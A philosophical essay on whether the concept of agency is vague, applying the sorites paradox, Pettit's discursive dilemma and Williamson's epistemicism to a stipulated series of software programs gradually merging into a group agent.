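# Whether Agency Can Be Vague

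## Agents, group agents and borderline cases

An agent is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its representations to further those goals. People are agents, and so, on most accounts, are many animals. A volcano is not an agent, and neither is the set of pedestrians on a street at noon. It is harder to classify a committee that meets twice a year and rarely keeps to its decisions, or a collection of programs that coordinate on some tasks but not others. An observer may be unsure whether there is one agent there or only several, even after learning exactly who did what. Philosophers call a word vague when it has borderline cases like these, which it neither clearly fits nor clearly fails to fit. Whether agency is vague, and what it would mean for something to be a borderline agent, are questions for both the philosophy of action and the philosophy of language and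 logic, where puzzles about vague words go back to the fourth century BC.

### What it takes to be an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed an account of agency that covers individuals and groups alike. List and Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that there really are corporate agents, over and above the individuals who compose them. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on that book and gives three conditions that an entity must meet to be an intentional agent:

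- It has representational states, which encode how it takes things to be (its "beliefs").
- It has motivational states, which encode how it would have things be (its "desires" or "goals").
- It can act on its surroundings under the guidance of both kinds of state, doing what serves its goals if its beliefs are right.

Someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and walks to the kitchen meets all three, and so does a fairly simple machine. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes a robot whose only goal is for the objects on a table top to stand upright. When its receptors scan the table and register a bottle on its side, the robot's internal state changes, and that state steers its wheels, grippers and levers according to the bottle's size, shape and distance. Odd lighting can mislead the robot about where a glass is, and it may knock a cup near the edge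 onto the floor. Pettit requires only that it be reliable in normal circumstances.

Unlike the robot, the sunflower is not an agent on Pettit's account, although it reliably turns to face the sun. It lacks flexibility, since an agent has to keep pursuing its goal through changes in its situation that are "more significant, intuitively" than changes in the angle of the sun. A machine that could right only one model of bottle, always in the same spot, would be closer to the sunflower than to the robot, and the definition doesn't fix how many models and positions it would have to handle to count as an agent. The conditions for agency therefore leave room for vagueness even before they are applied to groups.

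*A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) describes List and Pettit's model as functional. The model specifies what an agent's states do and leaves open what they consist of, so neurons, circuits or the minutes of a meeting could all in principle serve as those states. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's related test counts anything as an intentional system if its behaviour is "usefully and voluminously predictable" on the assumption that it has beliefs and desires. The solar system fails this test because physics predicts it better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains, realists about mental states require the right internal states with the right contents as well as predictive success, and it is far from obvious whether artificial systems have such states.

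Some accounts require much more than the three conditions. Donald Davidson thought that beliefs and desires require language, which rules out dogs as well as the table robot. Harry Frankfurt emphasized second-order desires (wanting to be moved by one desire and not by another), though he used them to distinguish persons from other agents, and Michael Bratman's "full-blown agency" involves policies about which of one's desires to treat as reasons when deliberating. Alfred Mele replies to such demands that a theory of intentional action does not have to be a theory of the most refined kind of human action, which seems right. Other accounts require phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, separates agency from consciousness and argues tentatively that group agents exist but are not conscious.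 Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, count bacteria as minimal agents without attributing any representations to them, but their account requires a metabolism, so it excludes every existing robot.

These are disagreements about what agency is. Even if philosophers settled all of them, a committee or a machine could still meet the agreed conditions only to some degree. List and Pettit's conditions are convenient to hold fixed because they apply to individuals, groups and programs in the same terms.

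### When a group is an agent

A group agent is a collective that itself meets the conditions for agency, whereas an aggregate is a collection of interacting agents that does not. List counts firms, courts, universities and states as group agents. He does not count workers on strike or villagers who cooperate on a public good, because he thinks agency remains with the individuals even though they act together.

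Pettit argues that acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. He imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in trouble in the water. None of them can manage a rescue alone, but a human chain is the obvious plan, so they form one and save the child. They have acted jointly and on purpose. But nothing about how the group is organised settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the same people had been out hiking and had found the child on a crumbling cliff. One can only guess what helpful individuals would come up with. A company or a club, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations. Pettit therefore thinks there is a fact about what it would do, though he adds that this fact is "indeterminate in certain ways".

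Having a procedure is still not enough, because some procedures produce a set of judgments that nobody could act on. Suppose a housing association with three members, A, B and C, will buy a building if it is both sound and affordable. Let p be "the building is sound" and q be "the building is affordable". The letters and votes are Pettit's, and the building is added as an illustration.

| | p | q | p and q |
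| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member is consistent. A thinks the building is sound but too expensive, C thinks it is affordable but unsound, and B thinks it is both sound and affordable and would buy it. Yet if the association takes the majority view on every question, it holds that the building is sound, that it is affordable, and that it is not both. These judgments cannot all be true, and the first two support buying while the third supports not buying. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, in which a group may have to choose between following its members on each issue and being rational as a whole. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), he presents it as a generalised version of the "doctrinal paradox", which legal scholars had found in the decisions of courts with several judges.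 The problem extends beyond majority voting. In 2002 List and Pettit proved a theorem, since extended by others, that roughly any procedure that fixes the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue is liable to the same problem.

There are four consistent sets of views on the three questions (accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither). If each of the three members is equally likely to hold any of them, independently of the others, then 6 of the 64 possible combinations produce the clash, or a little over 9 percent. An association that merely adds up votes would therefore look coherent most of the time, and an observer might have to wait for a clash to see that nothing in its organisation keeps it coherent.

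Pettit's remedy is what he calls a straw-vote procedure. The members vote on an issue and adopt the result if it is consistent with their earlier votes. If it is not, they identify the smallest set of votes that conflict, discuss them, and give up at least one. The housing association could reverse its judgment that the building is sound, reverse its judgment that it is affordable, or keep both judgments and buy the building. Whichever it chooses, it ends up with a judgment that a majority of its members voted against.

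A group that repairs inconsistencies among its judgments is a better candidate for agency than one that only counts votes, for two reasons. First, it can act on its judgments, because they no longer conflict. Second, its judgments can differ from those of most of its members. When a group follows the majority on every issue, anyone can find out what "the group thinks" about p by counting the members who think p, so talk of the group's beliefs looks like shorthand. After a repair, counting members is no longer a reliable method. The association may hold that the building is unsound while two of its three members think it sound, because the association needs to keep this judgment consistent with its others. This is the sense in which Pettit says such a group has a mind of its own.

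One objection is that the members still do everything the group does. Pettit agrees that they remain in charge, but he denies that the group's view on each issue follows from their views on that issue. Consistency alone also does not show that a group is an agent in its own right. A group that obeys a dictator will be as consistent as the dictator is, and Pettit concedes that such a group may be nothing more than one powerful individual with many helpers. A group can also fail to repair its inconsistencies. If nobody will give up a vote, the association "would fail as a purported group" and might have to dissolve. Between an association that always repairs its inconsistencies and one that never does, there are others that do so usually or half the time.

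(Pettit has a further requirement for human groups, which is that members knowingly go along with their parts. He does not extend it to ant colonies and beehives. He counts these as agents too, although each insect plays its part more or less mechanically.)

### What makes a word vague

The standard example of a vague word is "heap". Ten thousand grains of sand piled up make a heap, and one grain does not. Vague words have three distinguishing features.

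Vague words have borderline cases, to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when the relevant facts are known. A small mound of a few dozen grains may be a borderline case of "heap", and counting the grains does not help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that are borderline only relative to some method from cases that are borderline absolutely. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese may be able to settle the question by calculating his body mass index. No possible method of inquiry would settle an absolute borderline case, and the debate about vagueness concerns these cases.

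Borderline cases have no apparent boundary either. Nobody can identify the number of grains at which heaps begin, or the number at which the doubtful cases begin, just as it is unclear when day becomes twilight and when twilight becomes night. Vagueness about which cases are borderline is called higher-order vagueness.

The third mark is that vague words are liable to the sorites paradox (from *soros*, Greek for heap), usually credited to Eubulides of Miletus. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, presents it as three judgments that each seem true and that contradict one another:

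1. Ten thousand grains make a heap.
2. Adding or removing a single grain never changes whether a collection is a heap.
3. One grain does not make a heap.

By the second judgment, if ten thousand grains make a heap, so do 9,999, and so do 9,998. After 9,999 removals, the single grain left is still a heap, which contradicts the third judgment. The argument also runs the other way. If one grain is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, then ten thousand grains are not a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* points out that the two directions together would make every collection of grains both a heap and not a heap.

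A sorites series is a row of cases like this, running from a clear yes to a clear no, in which neighbouring cases differ too little to seem to matter. The second judgment is the tolerance premise, which in general form is that one small step in the series never changes whether the word applies. It is the obvious premise to reject, and the logician George Boolos pointed out that there is a case against it apart from the paradox, since it implies absurdities such as "if ten thousand grains make a heap, so does one grain" (his own example concerned the word "child"). But in classical logic, if the premise is false, then some number of grains makes a heap and one fewer does not. Most people find that about as hard to believe as the paradox.

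"Agent" appears to behave in the same way. One can construct a sorites series (the coupling series) in which a hundred programs come to share a common decision procedure. At each step, they use it for one more out of every hundred decisions. The series starts with a hundred separate agents and ends with a fair case for a single group agent.

### What is not vagueness

It is easy to mistake other things for vagueness, and several of them turn up in arguments about agency.

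A property can come in degrees without the term for it being vague. Weight comes in degrees, but "heavier than one kilogram" has a sharp limit. Likewise, a committee can repair any share of its inconsistencies, from none to all, and someone could define a "repairing committee" as one that repairs more than half. That term would have a graded basis but would not be vague. There may also be degrees of agency, but that would not settle whether the word "agent" has a sharp cutoff somewhere on the scale. Égré also notes that vagueness need not involve a single scale. With a word like "intelligent", it is unclear which qualities matter and how to weigh them against each other. "Agent" may well be like this, if one system has rich representations and hardly any power to act and another has the reverse.

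Ambiguity is also different from vagueness. An estate agent is an agent in the sense of acting on someone's behalf, and a cleaning agent is one in the sense of having effects. A speaker can resolve this ambiguity by saying which sense of "agent" she means, but this does not settle borderline cases. Even after explaining that she means a system with beliefs, goals and the capacity to act on them, she will still not know whether to call the half-organised committee an agent. Égré classes vagueness as a form of ambiguity because a vague word also has many possible interpretations, but he adds that these lie close together (such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" for "tall"), while the two meanings of "bat" are unrelated. A way of making a vague word precise is called a precisification. It is admissible if it respects the clear cases and the links between cases. For instance, it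 must not count one committee as an agent and deny this of another that is better organised in every respect.

Uncertainty about whether a group is an agent can also come from plain ignorance. Suppose a company's board meets in secret, and outsiders cannot tell whether it reconciles its decisions or just tallies votes. They will not know whether the company is a group agent, but they could find out by reading the minutes. The company would be a borderline case if they still could not tell after learning everything there was to find out.

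Of the cases that resemble vagueness, the unfinished definition is the hardest to tell apart from it. A legislature could grant the status of "corporate agent" to every association that settles more than 60 percent of its business by a common procedure, withhold it from every association below 40 percent, and make no provision for the rest. An association at 50 percent would neither have the status nor lack it. But the gap has exact boundaries, so it doesn't give rise to a sorites argument, and the legislature could close it by passing an amendment. *Vagueness as Indeterminacy* discusses a similar case from science. "Mass", as a Newtonian physicist used it, was indeterminate between two quantities that later physics distinguishes, but the word does not seem vague, because it is perfectly determinate which two quantities are in question. Such examples are a problem for the view that vagueness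 just is unsettled meaning. The meanings of "heap" and "agent" seem unsettled, but so does the extent to which they are unsettled.

There are three main theories of what a borderline case is. Epistemicism, which Timothy Williamson defends, is the view that vague words have sharp cutoffs that we cannot know. Supervaluationism, one form of which Keefe (2000) defends, is the view that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Degree theories hold that a sentence such as "this committee is an agent" can be true to any degree from 0 (wholly false) to 1 (wholly true).

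## Step-by-step series from separate agents to a group agent

### The coupling series

The series starts with a hundred programs, each managing the stock of one shop in a chain. Each program has a record of what is on the shop's shelves and a ranking of aims (for example, avoiding empty shelves ranks above avoiding waste), and it uses both to work out a plan. By List and Pettit's conditions, each program is a simple agent, much like Pettit's table robot.

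Every week each program makes one decision of each of a hundred kinds, such as how much milk to order, when to cut the price of bread, and whether to accept a late delivery. In system S0 each program makes all its decisions alone. In S1 the programs settle one kind of decision by a common procedure, in S2 two kinds, and so on up to S100, where they settle all hundred kinds that way. In the common procedure, the programs compile their separate reports into one record of facts and use one ranking of aims for all the shops and one plan. No single program is in charge of the procedure. If one program's records and aims overrode the others', S100 might be one powerful agent with ninety-nine helpers, as Pettit says of a group that obeys a dictator.

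The order in which the programs hand over their decisions matters. If they began with the thirty kinds of decision that concern buying, S30 would contain something like a purchasing cooperative. That could be a group agent within its own field, just as a firm can be one even though its employees choose their own dinners. The shared kinds in the coupling series are therefore scattered across the business. When the common procedure orders extra ice cream for a hot weekend, some programs may still refuse late deliveries or fill their freezers with fish, and the plan fails in those shops. This happens less often as the programs share more kinds of decision.

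The verdicts on the series are stipulations, and nobody has measured them:

- S0 to S40 are clearly not group agents.
- S41 to S64 are borderline cases.
- S65 to S100 clearly are group agents.

The arguments would not change if the borderline cases were placed between S20 and S90 instead. The exact limits at 41 and 64 are also artificial, since higher-order vagueness would blur them in a real series. They make it possible to discuss specific examples, such as S50.

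### The sorites argument

The sorites argument on this series runs as follows:

1. S0 is not a group agent.
2. For every i from 0 to 99, if Si is not a group agent, then the next system in the series is not a group agent either.
3. Therefore S100 is not a group agent.

The first premise is true because the programs in S0 have no common record, aims or plan. The second, the tolerance premise, is plausible because so little changes at each step. Between S52 and S53, for example, the programs might start deciding together how long to keep unsold flowers, while everything else stays the same. It is hard to believe that this creates a new agent. But the conclusion is false, since S100 has one set of facts and aims and acts on them in every shop.

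As with heaps, the argument also runs in reverse, from S100 down to S0, and would imply that S0 is a group agent. So anyone who accepts that S100 is not a group agent needs a reason to trust the small steps in only one direction.

The tolerance premise is a series of a hundred conditional statements, running from "if S0 is not a group agent, neither is S1" to "if S99 is not a group agent, neither is S100". Given the stipulated verdicts, the first 40 conditionals are true because each connects two systems that are clearly not group agents. The last 35, starting with the one from S65 to S66, have a false "if" clause, which makes them true in classical logic. The other 25 run from the conditional linking S40 and S41 to the one linking S64 and S65. If the reasoning is valid, at least one of these 25 must be less than true, although none looks less plausible than its neighbours.

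### The joining series

The programs could get to the same end by another route. In the joining series each program hands over all its decisions at once, and they do this one after another, so that in Jn there are n programs that run entirely on the common procedure while the rest work alone. J0 is the same system as S0, and J100 is the same as S100. In between, the two series differ even where the amount of sharing is equal. The hundred programs make 10,000 decisions a week between them:

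| System | Shared decisions | Who shares them | Is there a group agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S2 | 200 | all hundred programs, 2 decisions each | clearly not |
| J2 | 200 | two programs, all their decisions | perhaps, with two members |
| S50 | 5,000 | all hundred programs, 50 decisions each | borderline |
| J50 | 5,000 | fifty programs, all their decisions | yes, with fifty members |

List and Pettit's conditions include no minimum size, so a fully coupled pair may already be a group agent, even though it makes only 2 percent of the decisions. J1 contains no group agent, because a procedure that only one program uses is not shared. From J2 onwards, each step changes which collection is the agent. In J50, the agent is the fifty coupled programs, not the whole hundred. In J51, it is a new agent made up of fifty-one programs, or perhaps the same agent with a new member, just as a company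 remains the same company when it hires someone.

A sorites argument about whether there is any group agent is weak in the joining series, because the answer may change at J2 for an easily understood reason. An argument about whether all hundred programs together are a group agent is also less compelling, because at every stage before J100 at least one identifiable program has not joined. The coupling series is the better test of vagueness, since each step affects all the programs alike and changes only how tightly they are coupled.

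### From graded conditions to a vague word

A sorites argument alone doesn't prove that a term is vague, since we can also construct one for "heavier than one kilogram", where it fails at a known point. To show that agency is vague, we need a reason to think that "agent" has no such point, or at least none that anyone could pick out on principle.

Amaya, in *“Free Will” is Vague*, gives a two-step argument about a related term that can serve as a model. He first observes that people can meet philosophers' conditions for free action to different degrees. On one account, a free agent must be able to act otherwise. This is hard for someone with a compulsive urge, easy for someone with well-trained self-control, and somewhere in between for most people. On another account, a free agent must be able to recognise and respond to moral reasons, which people do more or less reliably. Amaya thinks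 that if the things that make an action free come in degrees, freedom seems to as well.

Amaya next argues that no sharp boundary divides these degrees. Some of the conditions have a precise scale, but no point on it looks important enough to be the boundary. Suppose that a choice is free only if earlier events left its probability below 1. Critics of this view have complained that at 0.99 the agent hardly seems to have had a real alternative, and that near 0.5 the choice begins to look like chance. Amaya does not need to endorse these complaints to argue that there is no principled way to choose a number. Other distinctions, such as the one between responding to moral reasons and responding only to prudential ones, do look important but have no scale on which to locate a boundary. A legal system can fix the exact age at which childhood ends only by stipulating it.

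The argument does not automatically carry over to agency. Amaya contrasts the difference between free and unfree actions with the difference between actions and mere behaviour, which he gives as an example of a categorical difference. Agency has more to do with the latter, so both steps need their own support.

There is plenty of support for the claim that agency comes in degrees. A common record can cover more or fewer facts, a ranking of aims can leave more or fewer conflicts open, and a plan can guide more or less of what the members do. Several accounts of agency in AI systems also treat it as having degrees or several dimensions. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites Floridi and Sanders, who treat interactivity, autonomy and adaptability as progressively more demanding marks of an agent, and Dung, whose dimensions are goal-directedness,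 autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality.

The claim about boundaries also holds for the coupling series. The series has a precise scale from 0 to 100, but a difference of one point is never important enough to explain why one system is an agent and the next is not. The important factors are whether the group carries its plans through when circumstances change and whether it repairs its contradictions, and these abilities have no exact minimum. It is unclear how many disturbances a group must be able to cope with, just as it was unclear how many models of bottle Pettit's robot must be able to set upright.

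Someone might accept all this and still deny that agency comes in degrees. Applicants meet a college's requirements to different extents, but nobody who gets in is "more accepted" than anyone else. Amaya replies that even if freedom is like this, the threshold for it is vague, and he compares the word "adult". Perhaps all adults are equally adult, but the word has borderline cases because there is no exact point at which a child becomes one. The reply seems right, and it shows that the argument about agency does not need agency to come in degrees, as it first appeared to. "Group agent" is vague whether S65 and S100 are agents to the same degree or to different degrees.

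However, the argument shows only that nobody has a principled reason to put the cutoff in one place rather than another, not that there is no cutoff. An epistemicist can agree and still hold that a cutoff exists, as she would for "heap". Amaya deliberately leaves the choice between theories of vagueness open. So the argument implies that "agent" is vague in the same way as "heap" and "bald", whatever the right account of those words is.

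### Four possible answers

One can reach the same conclusion by elimination. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, sets out four possible answers to which systems are conscious: none are, all are, a sharp line separates those that are from those that are not, or there are borderline cases. These are the only options, because if some systems are conscious and others are not, the division between them is either sharp or not. The same holds for the question of which collections of agents are group agents.

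Some philosophers hold that no collection of agents is itself an agent. According to Fourie, Lewis argued shortly after the Second World War that only individuals act and that talk of collective agency is at most shorthand for many individual acts. Velasquez argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members. He allows that one can treat a group as if it had intentions, but thinks that real intentions belong to a conscious mind. French took the opposite view of corporations, arguing that an organisation chart and a set of decision rules can turn individuals' acts into a corporate decision.

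The housing association is a problem for Lewis's position because it can hold a judgment that most of its members reject. Velasquez's position makes consciousness a condition of agency, and anyone who accepts that should also doubt that the hundred stock-keeping programs are agents. More importantly, neither position avoids the choice between a sharp line and borderline cases. Even if groups have only "as if" intentions, it is useful to attribute them to S100 and pointless to attribute them to S0, and the systems in between are as hard to classify as before. Schwitzgebel responds similarly to philosophers who deny that consciousness exists. He asks them to substitute some less loaded property that is present in the familiar cases, and then asks whether that property has a sharp boundary.

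The opposite extreme is that every collection of agents is a group agent. A hundred programs form more than 10^30 collections of two or more, and on this view each collection is already an agent in S0, where no program takes any notice of the others. *Just aware enough* (2026) connects the classification of distributed AI systems with Peter van Inwagen's question of when several things make up one whole. Some metaphysicians answer "always", but even if any two programs make up a whole, it doesn't follow that the whole has aims. Most of these collections have no record or plan that could guide anything they do. *Just aware enough* warns that treating every collection of AI components as a unified agent may hide important differences. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) begins with one such difference, between a well-organised team and a random assortment of individuals who each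 go their own way.

If there is a sharp line, we should be able to say what is special about the place where it falls. The clearest breaks in the coupling series are at its ends. The programs first acquire a common procedure between S0 and S1, and Held, whom Fourie cites, thought that a collective with a decision procedure can be morally responsible while a random collection cannot. But if agency began there, the programs would become a group agent by agreeing only on how long to keep flowers. A line between S99 and S100 would be just as implausible, because it would disqualify a group for leaving one kind of decision to its members. Nothing about carrying out plans changes suddenly at the midpoint, though it is a natural place for a line in a vote. Some coupled systems change their behaviour abruptly at a critical strength of coupling, and a series of that kind might have a better candidate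 for a sharp line.

In Schwitzgebel's terms, group agency looks like a categorical property with a graded basis. His example is baldness. People are bald, not bald, or in between, depending on the number and thickness of their hairs, which vary by small amounts. He contrasts this with an electron being in its lowest orbital, which has a sharp natural boundary if we set aside quantum superposition. For epistemicists, who think that even "green" has an exact limit, he suggests asking instead whether "conscious" is more like "green" or more like "being in the lowest orbital". We can ask the same about "group agent". Ruling out a natural break puts it in the same class as "green", though it could still have an exact cutoff that we can't know, as epistemicists believe.

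### Founding acts

A company comes into being when a registrar enters it in the register, and a club when its members adopt a set of rules. If group agents begin with acts like these, each has a sharp beginning, and the coupling series is misleading because it leaves out the founding act.

Registration gives a group a legal status at an exact time. But a shell company with no staff and no business has that status without pursuing any goals, and friends may run a food bank for years before they register it. A founding act can also change how a group works. The members might adopt a constitution at eight in the evening and go straight from S10 to S90. Skipping the borderline cases does not show that there are none, just as "dark" is still a vague word even though switching off a lamp takes a room from light to dark in an instant.

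It is also difficult to say who performs the founding act. Pettit holds that group agents are "made, not born", and Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks who makes them. On Pettit's account the members do, when they adopt a procedure for repairing inconsistencies among their majority judgments. Townsend grants that these inconsistencies can be a problem for the members before there is a group agent. He contrasts a panel of judges with three viewers whom a television station interviews about its schedule. A majority of the viewers wants diving to replace one of two programmes, but a majority also wants to keep each programme. This inconsistency is a problem for the station but not for the viewers, who have no purpose that their combined answers must serve. The judges do have such a purpose, and for this it is enough that each of them intends that they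 achieve it together, intends to do a part because the others do, and knows that all this is common knowledge.

Townsend thinks the account becomes circular when the members respond to the clashes. To reason as a group, the members have to let the group's judgments override their own, which makes them something like parts in the machinery of another agent. He argues that people can't intend this as their own contribution to a joint action, any more than someone can intend to discover a partner's affair by accident. And when a group takes a straw vote and revises its judgments, the group seems to be doing the reasoning, so it must already exist. Townsend compares this problem to Hegel's question about who is to frame a people's constitution, since a mere heap of individuals can't do it and individuals who are already a people don't need to.

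The argument about intention seems too strong. A footballer can agree before the match to abide by the referee's decisions, even those she will think wrong, and in doing so she plays her part. The dilemma from Hegel is more serious, but it assumes there is nothing between a heap of individuals and a finished group.

Gradual formation provides what is missing. Separate agents make agreements all the time, so the programs in S0 could agree on a common rule for returned goods, which would bring them to S1. Each later step needs only as much organisation as they already have. Nobody has to found the group agent, just as nobody had to found Italian for Latin to turn into it. Townsend mentions that collective reasoning might come about without anyone achieving it, and he expects Pettit to reject this as mysterious. It is less mysterious if agents bring about each step in ordinary ways, even though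 nobody brings about the process as a whole.

Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, describes how people could be partway through such a process. Groups can have more or less "corporality", which has at least three ingredients: members know what the others believe and want, can coordinate their plans, and are willing to bear the costs of doing their parts. A hundred people who live in one village, talk regularly and care about one another might have a high degree of corporality. If they also agree on most things, Roelofs calls them quasi-agential. They tend to act together on the beliefs and desires they share, but they don't reliably repair contradictions, and they have no joint view where they disagree. Such a group isn't yet a group agent, but it has a motive to set up procedures against contradictions and cooperates enough to make them work.

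Townsend also asks whose reasoning it is when members repair a contradiction, which gradual formation does not settle. In S20 the programs reason as separate agents, and in S90 the group reasons. In S50 it is as unclear who is reasoning as whether there is a group agent. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's status depends partly on whether others recognise it as an agent. This doesn't give group agency a sharp starting point either, since some of a committee's partners may deal with it as one body while others still phone individual members.

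Groups can also form without anyone intending it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that systems of many AI agents may be designed deliberately but may also emerge from markets in AI services, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* raises the possibility that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with its own goals. People may still describe such a group as if it began with a founding act. Rousseau wrote that the social contract creates a collective body "at that very instant", and *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) points out that he did not need a historical meeting at which anyone signed it.

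### Real borderline cases

The most familiar case is a loosely run committee. It adopts a budget and roughly keeps to it, but it has also promised the same room to two clubs, and whether anyone sorts out such clashes depends on who turns up. Someone who had read all the minutes could predict fairly well what the committee would do next and still not know whether to call it an agent. Calling it quasi-agential, Roelofs's intermediate category, would replace one boundary with two, both vague because corporality and consistency come in degrees.

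An ant colony doesn't fit on the coupling series, because the series begins with a hundred clear agents and it is doubtful how much of an agent a single ant is. Pettit counts the colony as a whole as an agent. It sends more workers to a richer source of food and finds another way when something blocks a trail. But it is unclear whether the chemical trails and the movements of workers represent where the food is, or whether the colony only responds to its surroundings as a sunflower does, in a more elaborate way. Part of this doubt is about what a representation is, and a better theory might remove it. The rest is about how much flexibility is enough for agency, and in that respect the colony is a borderline case like the committee.

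A recent candidate for a borderline case is the collection of roughly 1,200 AI agents that shared a message board in July 2026, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Grinbaum sees in it "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation", and notes that its membership kept changing and it had no unified procedure for making decisions. That description fits a borderline case, but it also fits a highly organised collection that is clearly not an agent.

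## The view that agency has a sharp cutoff we cannot know

Epistemicists hold that one system in the coupling series is the first group agent. Suppose it is S53. Then S52 is just a hundred programs that coordinate on many of their decisions, while S53 is an agent in its own right, and the only difference is that the programs in S53 share one more kind of decision. Nobody could discover that the change happens there, even with complete records of both systems. Each system from S41 to S64 either is a group agent or isn't, and it is a borderline case because we can't know which.

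Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of this view. In *Vagueness* (1994) he argues that a heap of sand taken apart grain by grain stops being a heap at one particular grain, and that we cannot know which. Domosławski (2022), in a doctoral thesis on epistemicism, divides the argument into stages: classical logic and some principles about truth imply that vague words have sharp boundaries, these boundaries could easily have been in slightly different places, and a belief that could so easily have been false isn't knowledge.

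### Logic and the first group agent

S0 is not a group agent and S100 is. In classical logic, each system between them either is a group agent or is not. Suppose that no system is the first group agent. Then the tolerance premise is true, and by the sorites argument S100 is not a group agent. But S100 is a group agent, so some system must be the first. The proof doesn't identify that system, just as we can prove that a book with misprints has a first misprinted page without finding that page.

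One might try to avoid a hidden cutoff by saying that "S50 is a group agent" is neither true nor false. Williamson argues that this leads to a contradiction. He relies on two principles, which Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, states roughly as follows:

- If someone says that P, what they say is true if and only if P.
- If someone says that P, what they say is false if and only if not P.

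Suppose someone claims that S50 is a group agent, and the claim is neither true nor false. Since it is not true, the first principle implies that S50 is not a group agent. Since it is not false, the second implies that it is not the case that S50 is not a group agent. These two results contradict each other.

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, questions how strongly the principles must be read. Someone who thinks some sentences have no truth value can accept that whenever either "S50 is a group agent" or "it is true that S50 is a group agent" is true, so is the other. But if the first has no truth value, the second is false, because it says that a sentence is true when it isn't. It then no longer follows from "it is not true that S50 is a group agent" that S50 is not one. Williamson replies by asking what more the sentence's truth could require than that S50 is a group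 agent. That is a good question, but it shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the matter.

Wright also rejects truth-value gaps as an account of borderline cases. Two competent judges can disagree about whether S50 is a group agent without either having made an error. If S50 had a third status that excluded both being and not being a group agent, both judges would be wrong. Wright therefore treats a borderline case as one that nothing has settled, which is compatible with either verdict. This view doesn't require anyone to claim that the sentence is neither true nor false, so Williamson's argument does not apply to it. One can still express the lack of a boundary by saying that no system that is definitely not a group agent comes just before one that definitely is, and this claim doesn't lead to a sorites paradox. An epistemicist can accept it too, by taking "definitely" to mean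 "knowably".

Roy Sorensen, another epistemicist, argues for a sharp cutoff without relying on principles about truth. Suppose two identical chains of shops both go through the coupling series, adding one shared kind of decision a week, and the second chain starts a day after the first. It seems obvious that the first chain also finishes first, so there must be a day on which it has become a group agent and the second has not. But the chains are never more than one step apart, so a single step must make the difference. Wright replies that starting first guarantees finishing first only if the finish is at least as precise as the start. The programs begin to share decisions at an exact time, but "has become a group agent" is vaguer, and a day's head start may be too short to make any definite difference to whether it applies.

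Epistemicism could still be true after these replies, but its defenders can no longer claim that every alternative is incoherent. The better case for it compares its advantages and disadvantages with those of its rivals. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, argues that epistemicism preserves classical logic and the usual principles about truth, with their simplicity, power and record of success. Mathematicians reason classically, as Domosławski notes, and it would be odd to revise their logic because of puzzles about heaps. The strength of this case depends on whether any rival can keep the same principles without hidden cutoffs. Some philosophers now claim to have such theories, and Domosławski treats their challenge as the third stage of the debate, after early attacks on epistemicism's implausibility and later ones on its technical details.

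Dorr gives an argument that makes epistemicism harder to dismiss. Either S50 is a group agent or it is not. We don't know that it is, and we don't know that it isn't. So, either way, there is something we don't know. The argument does not use the concepts of truth or a sentence, and anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find fault with reasoning that would be unremarkable on any other subject.

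### Margins for error

Epistemicists must explain why we can't find the cutoff they believe exists. Williamson's explanation starts from ordinary inexact knowledge. Someone looking at a stadium crowd judges that it has more than 20,000 people, and it happens to have 20,001. Her belief is true, but she would have formed the same belief about a crowd of 19,999, so she doesn't know it. She can know just by looking that a crowd exceeds 20,000 only if it does so by a wide enough margin.

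Suppose the cutoff in the coupling series is at S53 and the margin is 12 steps. Then one can know that Si is a group agent only if every system up to 12 steps below it is also a group agent. This requires i − 12 to be at least 53, so i must be at least 65. Likewise, one can know that Si is not a group agent only if no system up to 12 steps above it is a group agent. This requires i + 12 to be at most 52, so i must be at most 40.

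| Systems | Is it a group agent? | What we can know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S0 to S40 | no | that it is not |
| S41 to S52 | no | neither |
| S53 to S64 | yes | neither |
| S65 to S100 | yes | that it is |

The stadium is an imperfect model for this, because nobody has to guess how tightly the programs are coupled. The records show that the programs in S57 share exactly 57 kinds of decision. Also, if S57 is a group agent, then presumably anything organised in exactly that way would be one in any possible situation. Dorr points out that ordinary margins can't explain ignorance of necessary truths like this, because there are no similar situations in which they are false.

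Williamson therefore applies the margin to judgements. A person's judgement expresses knowledge only if, whenever they make the same judgement in similar situations, what they judge is true. The meaning of the words varies between these situations. *Social Construction and Indeterminacy* (Richardson 2024) quotes Williamson's example of someone who judges, correctly but by luck, that baldness is having fewer than 3,832 hairs on one's scalp. If people had used "bald" slightly differently, the word would have referred to having fewer than 3,831 hairs, and the same person might well have used the same sentence to say something false.

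Similarly, if people had talked about firms and committees slightly differently, the cutoff for "group agent" might have been anywhere from S41 to S65, without anyone noticing. Someone who says "S57 is a group agent" is right if the cutoff is at S53, but the same words would have been false if the cutoff had been at S60. "S65 is a group agent" would have been true with the cutoff anywhere in this range.

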